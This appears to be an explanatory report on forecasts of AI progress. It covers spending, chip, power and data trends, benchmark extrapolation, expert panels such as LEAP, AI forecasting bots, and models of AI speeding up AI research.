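Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have invested more in 2026 than analysts expected at the start of the year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

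The same analysts now expect spending to plateau. Vanguard's chart shows a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion for each later year to 2030. With flat spending, the computing capacity that companies add each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, perhaps 1.3× a year. Companies could still afford a single $200 billion cluster, at about a sixth of one year's spending, but the overall trend would not continue. The record of the 2026 consensus is a reason not to rely heavily on this forecast, which may only reflect analysts' reluctance to predict large increases several years ahead.

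The companies' accounts provide a better argument for a slowdown. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The estimate ranges from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on the starting date used to fit the trends. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash from operations, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

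A company can keep building after it runs out of spare cash. All five remained profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. But once growth depends on outside money, it can end quickly if lenders and shareholders lose confidence, even if the technology is still improving. Epoch AI's researchers studied Anthropic's finances in August 2026 and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to *AI data centers*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

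Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) gave three possible costs for the largest training cluster of 2030. The median was $200 billion. An aggressive scenario reached $1 trillion, and a conservative one, in which AI disappointed investors, levelled off at $30 billion. By spring 2026, a single site that Amazon had built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, represented about $35 billion in capital costs, roughly the conservative figure for 2030. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the $35 billion includes buildings and Anthropic need not use the whole site for one training run.

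### Chips

Epoch AI's projection for chips has so far been slightly too low. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, against a projected 2.3-fold. The world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Capacity would need to grow only 2.1-fold a year to reach 600 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that 250 million would be enough to provide one H100 for each worker's worth of tasks that people can do remotely.

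Supply also depends less on one company than it used to. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Demand has grown even faster, and Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for AI output was outrunning the capacity to produce it.

The growth rate of AI computing capacity depends heavily on the starting year. A January 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), put growth at 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×). In October, Epoch AI calculated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when buyers rushed for chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but much of the gap comes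 from whether they include that rush. Over four years, 3.3× a year compounds to a 119-fold increase and 2.5× to a 39-fold one. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence isn't statistically significant and any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

The largest training runs have also been growing faster than the total supply of chips. In 2025, one frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasted. Epoch AI's researchers took this as a sign that there was plenty of room to grow, but they also expected training compute to rise a thousandfold by 2030. The stock of chips, growing at 2.3× a year, would increase only about 64-fold. If runs don't get longer, a single run would then occupy about 40% of the world's AI chips.

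The developers as a group face the same constraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. After that, they could keep up the pace only if the whole industry built faster. With AI capital spending already near $1 trillion a year, this would require "dramatic economic changes", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Of the physical limits, this one seems the most likely to slow the growth of training compute before 2030.

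### Electricity

*AI in 2030* gives two estimates of AI's share of world electricity demand in 2030. The share is 1.2% if AI's electricity use grows by 1.6× a year, and 2.4%, or 640 terawatt-hours, if it doubles every year. These shares correspond to average power use of about 36 and 73 gigawatts.

The lower estimate already looks too low. By July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Even if the figure were only 20 gigawatts, growth of 1.6× a year would bring it above 36 gigawatts by the autumn of 2027. Data centres don't run at full power all the time, so actual consumption would reach that level somewhat later, but probably still years earlier than projected.

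Supplying one very large site is harder than supplying the same power in many places. The New Carlisle site has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly what a million American homes use. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and on that trend would reach 10 gigawatts around the end of 2028. Developers can get round a slow grid connection by generating power on site, with gas or with solar panels and batteries, or by spreading a training run over several data centres. Some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

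Construction plans suggest slower growth, however. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would pass 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by then. Companies may still announce a larger site, but one that takes nearly two years to build would have to start construction soon. Planned sites are also more likely to finish late than early.

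Epoch AI's researchers added up the electricity their 2025 scenarios would require to check whether the scenarios were too optimistic. In two of the three, the totals for 2030 were unreasonably high, so they lowered the investment figures. The $200 billion median reflects that correction. Extending each trend separately would have missed the conflict, because a spending trend does not show whether there will be enough electricity to run what the money buys.

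### Data

Text is the input closest to running out. People have produced somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (words or parts of words) of public text, and if past trends continue, a frontier model could need all of it before 2030. Images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold, if models can learn enough from them.

The more important substitute is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Most of this text is no use for training, because a model learns little from repeating itself. But when a computer can check the answers, developers can train on the correct attempts. For DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated data.

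This works well for mathematics and programming and less well where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A data shortage would therefore be unlikely to stop progress everywhere at once. It could leave AI much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement, and an average over many benchmarks might hide the difference if most of them test the first kind.

### From scale to test scores

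Having projected the inputs, Epoch AI's researchers turned to what the resulting models could do. They didn't calculate this from the compute figures. Their appendix explains that they took the best score on each benchmark at each date, rescaled it so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfection, and fitted an S-shaped curve against time:

score(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

The score passes 50% at date t₀, and s determines how quickly it rises. A score that rose from 20% to 50% in one year would reach 80% a year later and 94% the year after that.

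This equation doesn't include compute, so the curves would give the same dates even if compute grew half as fast. The link between scale and capability is a verbal argument that scores will keep rising because compute will keep growing. The capability forecasts therefore have less support than they would if they were calculated from the compute forecasts. Fitting scores against compute would have its own problems, since training compute explained less than half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

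The method also needs a benchmark on which models have started to make progress, because when every model scores zero, there is no basis for choosing one curve over another. Epoch AI's researchers therefore offered their projections as a minimum, and events in mathematics have shown that the outcome can be far above a minimum.

In a September 2025 forecast, AI might solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, and by 2030 it would help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs. The forecast listed "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement, but one that was still plausible before 2030. Two months later, the record on FrontierMath was 38% on the three easier tiers and 19% on the hardest, according to Epoch AI (2025). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann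 hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and computer checks confirmed it. Alpöge guided much of the approach. Anthropic had reported in October that Claude, with no human input, found the core algorithm for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science.

No benchmark in 2025 tested whether AI could prove new theorems, so the researchers had no trend to extend. They recognized that AI might do so, but their central forecast for 2030 was that it would be an assistant, and AI went well past that in fourteen months.

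AI's progress in software has also been faster than forecast. The researchers expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of small repairs to real programs, in 2026, and RE-Bench, whose research-engineering tasks take people about eight hours, in 2027. Time horizons for well-specified tasks are now about a working week. The researchers described a 2030 in which AI fixes faults, adds features and solves difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems, and that description fits 2026 fairly well. They were less sure about open-ended engineering, where models remain weaker.

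For biology, the researchers extended the curves and projected that AI would answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030 and predict how small molecules attach to proteins within a few years. They were much less certain about AI's progress in predicting how arbitrary pairs of proteins interact, because the data come from slow and expensive experiments.

The forecast for weather prediction is a list of expected milestones instead of a fitted curve. AI methods already beat traditional forecasts of variables such as temperature and wind by 10–30%, and the next gains should come from predicting rare events better and using new sources of measurements. Training GenCast, one of the leading systems, took five days on 32 chips, so progress in this field hardly depends on whether anyone builds a $200 billion cluster.

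### When the line bends

A trend can speed up or slow down. Progress could slow if money, chips or power ran short, or if larger models stopped improving enough to justify their cost. Epoch AI's researchers looked for signs of this second problem in GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used much more compute than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Past models had gained 14% and 19% on these tests for each tenfold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend, although scaling had become more expensive.

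New methods can speed up the trend, and they are hard to foresee. The researchers argued that even the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had not disrupted the growth of compute, so a new algorithm was unlikely to do so before 2030. But capability can depart from its trend even when the inputs stay on theirs. Ho and colleagues tested the prediction a forecaster would have made in September 2024 by extending the trend line for frontier models. It was slightly too low for the following year because developers had just begun to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

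Using all their data, Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In terms of the time horizon, the doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3. The change came some months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't fully explain it.

Which of these rates goes into the forecast depends on where the forecaster starts the fit. With a short window, a real change shows up sooner, but a few good months can look like a new trend. Over three years, using 0.69 units a year instead of the longer-run 0.55 makes the predicted horizon almost five times longer. Ho and colleagues also tested their change-detection method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but when nothing had changed, it still reported a change 38% of the time on average.

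Forecasters usually handle this uncertainty by widening their intervals, but many published intervals are still too narrow to cover it. The 90% bands around Epoch AI's benchmark curves reflect only the scatter of past scores around the fitted curve. They don't allow for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape or that the causes of the trend will change, and the researchers warned that the true uncertainty was larger. Their investment scenarios, which range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, cover more of the uncertainty because each assumes investors will behave differently.

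A few forecasters go further and assume that the doubling time itself will shrink. AI doing research is one possible cause, but another argument rests on how the time horizon is defined. A model that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If AI ever gets to that point, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially.

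It is hard to choose how much faster each doubling should be. Suppose the first doubling after November 2025 takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to 40 months (4/0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in March 2029. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months and the date moves to July 2032. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell whether the reduction is 10%, 5% or zero.

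## What experts and forecasters expect when asked

Past data can't show whether AI progress will hold its pace, speed up or stall, so many forecasts rely on judgement. They combine the answers of people who know the field or have a good forecasting record. The wording of a question alone can change the answer by decades.

### Who answers

For years, the most quoted dates came from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, which produced the 2047 date, is now mainly of historical interest. The respondents had no financial reason to be accurate.

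The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of them had finished in the top 2% in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

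Experts who agree to join may think differently from those who decline. The researchers could partly check for this because they had some information about everyone they invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. When the researchers gave more weight to answers from lab employees and less to answers from effective altruists, so that the sample resembled the invitation list, the results hardly changed.

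Weighting works only if the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so those forecasts leave out some of the best-informed people.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of these differences were statistically significant. The large disagreements were between individuals within each group.

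### Questions that someone can check

LEAP's researchers write down in advance what will count as an answer and who will decide, so that forecasters can't all claim to have been right. One question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. For the answer to be yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must report a solution. If people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have made it without AI.

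In 2025 the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 60%. A quarter said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so the proof of November 2026 may settle the question 14 years early, although under the rules it doesn't count until the Clay Institute reports it.

Forecasters also need a reason to give their real opinion. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy and scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r. The expected score is

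p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when r equals p, so a forecaster who exaggerates in either direction should expect a worse score.

For quantities such as electricity use, LEAP asks forecasters for three figures that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the 25% figure, the scoring rule penalizes a guess that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This gives forecasters a reason to set the figure low enough that the outcome is unlikely to fall below it.

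Careful drafting doesn't always make a question clear. Murphy and colleagues had to discard a question about AI in schools because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

### Combining the answers

Surveys usually report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. A few extreme answers barely affect it, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave central estimates of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more.

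To show the full spread, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three figures and then mixed the curves into one pooled distribution. For work hours, the middle half of this distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Its variance, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The experts' own uncertainty contributes 25 to the total variance and their disagreement contributes 100, or four-fifths of the total. Across all the LEAP questions where the researchers could make this calculation, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. If every expert accepted the same central forecast, about half of the variance would therefore remain.

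Pooling improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If each of n forecasters has an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the variance of the error to a hundredth of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a million forecasts cuts it only to about half. AI experts read many of the same papers and use the same models, so a panel of 339 contains far fewer than 339 independent opinions.

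AI models can have the same problem. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. The models' forecasts matched one another far more often than they matched the results, and taking the majority forecast did not improve accuracy.

### How wording moves a date

The most striking example is still the 2023 survey, in which the question about tasks produced a date 69 years earlier than the question about occupations, although an occupation consists of tasks. The gap surprised the researchers who ran the survey. Perhaps people imagine a laboratory test when they read "task" and a world without lawyers or nurses when they read "occupation".

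The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### The panel's long-range forecasts

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under its definition, AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.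 That is a higher standard of performance, but it may apply to fewer tasks.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists, and then a date assuming this happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's probability was 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

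The dates don't account for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 corrects for this.

| Year | Experts' chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. These dates are approximate because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people. Even so, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is too low to summarize as "experts expect AGI by 2050."

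The panel has also raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040. In the first and eighth waves, panellists compared that impact with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 an event on the scale of the rise of humans.

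Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents changed their answer by one level or less, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more.

Across all the experts in each wave, the average probability of level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, while the average for level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%. More of them now expect something like electricity, but the average probability of anything larger has barely changed. Nobody can score these answers because the researchers decided from the start that the question was too subjective to resolve.

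In the panel's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Why 2050 and not 2030

LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, compared with 2033 on Metaculus and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. LEAP's date is later partly because its definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the hardest one determines the date.

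The commercial conditions probably add less time. A model that a company uses only internally doesn't count, and neither does one that costs 50 times as much as a person. But if the cost of a given ability fell tenfold in a year, the expensive model would qualify a year later. Costs would have to fall very slowly for the cost condition to add a decade.

Requiring a majority of the panel to agree could add some delay, because people disagree even about what AI can already do. When LEAP's first wave described a "slow progress" scenario for 2030, some respondents thought AI had already reached that level in 2025, while one outside critic put the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 below 1 in 1,000. A majority might take years to recognise AGI, or might declare it too early if panellists forget how demanding the definition is.

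The two forecasts depend on different assumptions. LEAP's dates assume that agreement comes before 2100, which makes them earlier than the panel's overall view. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas LEAP's panellists had to allow for regulation, war and any other obstacles.

These differences could account for several years, but probably not for all 23. Many panellists expect slower progress than the trends imply. Definitions matter much less for METR's time horizon, yet the median expert expected 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2030, when models would have got there in under a year at a four-month doubling time. A new model reached the panel's range for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed.

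Experts also underestimated the pace of progress on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of them by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. Some of the panel had made much higher forecasts, which the median does not show. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

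### A share reported as a probability

One LEAP question comes closest to testing the cautiously optimistic projection, but the researchers misreported it. In the first wave, they described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and it finishes years of research in days, weeks or months.

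Murphy and colleagues reported predicted vote shares as probabilities when they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

A vote share and a probability are different things, as in an election. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. For LEAP's question, suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a smaller share b will choose it anyway. The share to expect is

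q = p·a + (1 − p)·b

and solving for the probability gives p = (q − b)/(a − b). An answer of 23% fits many beliefs. If the forecaster expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 10% to choose it otherwise, p is 19%. With 90% and 20%, p is only 4%, and with 70% and zero, it is 33%. The answer equals the probability when the forecaster expects the whole panel to recognise the right scenario, and otherwise only by coincidence.

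Some respondents probably gave a probability anyway. The scenarios were more than two pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The published average may therefore mix probabilities with answers to the question actually asked, and no formula can separate the two afterwards.

Critics raised the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers asked about vote shares because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but LEAP can still count the votes and score the forecasts. They also made the fair point that their main findings had other evidence behind them. They could have avoided the confusion by asking for each person's own probability first and the vote share second.

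The critics also objected that panellists had to choose the best match from three futures, and the new wording doesn't fix this. Even the slow future has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected AI to stall completely would still have to predict votes for "slow", so the 28% covers expectations ranging from no progress to considerable progress.

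The remaining 49% went to the moderate scenario. A government that quoted this figure as the experts' probability of that scenario would repeat the original mistake.

### AI systems join the forecasters

Unlike a panel, the prediction platform Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. The site displays a median that gives recent predictions more weight. This keeps the figure up to date, but nobody controls who takes part.

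Since 2024, Metaculus has also tested AI systems, or bots, against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The professionals answered 99 of them, and the organisers hid the professionals' answers from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

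The bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Human professionals still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

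A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the best ten, because the weaker bots added more error than the larger team could cancel out.

Some people who doubted that AI could forecast well have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and so is not neutral, but the Metaculus results support this view.

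There is a dispute about what results on another test, ForecastBench, mean. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test using dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In LEAP, the median forecast for when AI would beat the benchmark's human score had been 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

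Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the humans had last competed in July 2024. They had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to discussion and updating. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also suggests that AI systems may be copying the market. Every forecaster on a market question sees a recent price, which is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

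*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much copying would be worth. The scores below are from August 2026, on a scale where perfect forecasts would score 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
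| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. With so many entries, a few will look good by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, none did significantly better than the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest, and each did significantly better before the correction.

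Good Judgment is right that most of these scores are weak evidence of independent judgement. But copying doesn't explain Cassi AI's result, and the objection about outdated human scores doesn't apply to Metaculus, where the professionals compete every season. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as a team of very good human forecasters. Forecasts for 2030 or 2050 have no comparable track record, whether people or machines make them.

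An AI model that is good at science may still be poor at forecasting scientific progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, asking six models about advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4, the newest, picked the method that would succeed from four options 79% of the time, but was right only 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. Giving models more of the research available before the cutoff helped but didn't close the gap.

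All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. It predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that scientists published in December 2025. Some of this error comes from the test's design, because every date question was about an advance that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would therefore look too slow.

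The yes-or-no results are harder to excuse, because all six models scored below the 57% that Wu and colleagues calculate they would have got by always saying no. Most narrow scientific claims don't come true on schedule, so a cautious forecaster would usually say no.

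## How forecasts treat AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts based on trend lines and expert panels could both underestimate progress if AI takes over part of the work of improving AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the resulting feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. That labour raises total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Greater effort then produces a more capable model.

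This feedback loop accelerates progress only if AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each equal step in capability multiplies the research done per month by a, while the next step requires b times as much research because people have already used the easiest ideas. Each step then takes b/a times as long as the one before. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, each step takes three-quarters as long as the last, so if the first takes 12 months, infinitely many steps would take 48 months in total (12/0.25). With a = 1.5 and b = 2, each step takes a third longer than the last, so progress slows, though less than it would without AI's help.

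In both cases, AI research acceleration (the factor by which AI tools speed up AI progress) can be well above 1. A runaway occurs only if *a* stays larger than *b*, and nobody can measure either number well.

### Why partial automation has a ceiling

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. A job that took one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the untouched part and s/k for the rest. If AI makes 80% of AI research ten times faster, the time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so research could go at most 5 times as fast.

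| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes 10× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

Once the remaining human work takes up most of the time, making AI faster barely speeds up research. Automating more of the work helps more, and the last few per cent matter most. Raising the automated share from 80% to 95% quadruples the maximum speed-up, and full automation removes the limit. This is why forecasters focus so much on the date when AI can do all of a job, even if by then it has been doing most of it for years.

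People can also get around the ceiling by changing how they work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law would allow an eightfold increase only if coding had previously taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, people now write code to settle questions they used to settle in other ways, or the extra code is worth less. In a personal note, METR's Kwa (2026) assumed that the quality and wordiness of the code had not changed. Under that assumption, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption is generous because AI easily produces long code.

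### Computing power and waiting

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI labour doesn't supply it. If every idea has to pass through a human stage and a computing stage that originally took equal time, Amdahl's formula applies again and infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a gentler assumption that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

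research = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

In this formula, more labour can always make up for missing compute, so the pace of research has no ceiling. With compute fixed, though, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour, and raising it tenfold takes 100 times the labour. Much of the argument about a runaway is over which of these two formulas is closer to the truth.

Some work also has to happen in order, because a team can't choose its second experiment until the first has finished, and a large training run may take months. A thousand copies of a model can read a thousand papers at once, but they can't shorten that wait by working in parallel. Cotra similarly points out that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person, so making research "ten times faster" is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day.

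Davidson considers it possible that some of the best algorithms only work, or only have clear benefits, at larger scales. If so, progress in software would also depend on the growth of training compute, even with unlimited AI labour.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best-known attempt to put the whole feedback loop into one forecast. It simulates AI development many times, with different values for the uncertain quantities each time. In each simulation, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. This automation speeds up research, so capability rises faster.

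The forecasters report when the simulations reach certain milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later, followed by Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, the last milestone, is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

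The model needs an anchor, a trend measurable today that indicates how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. At first the only anchor was METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most aggressive forecaster, cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by more than six months.

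In August 2026 the project added two more anchors, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Of the two, its forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027.

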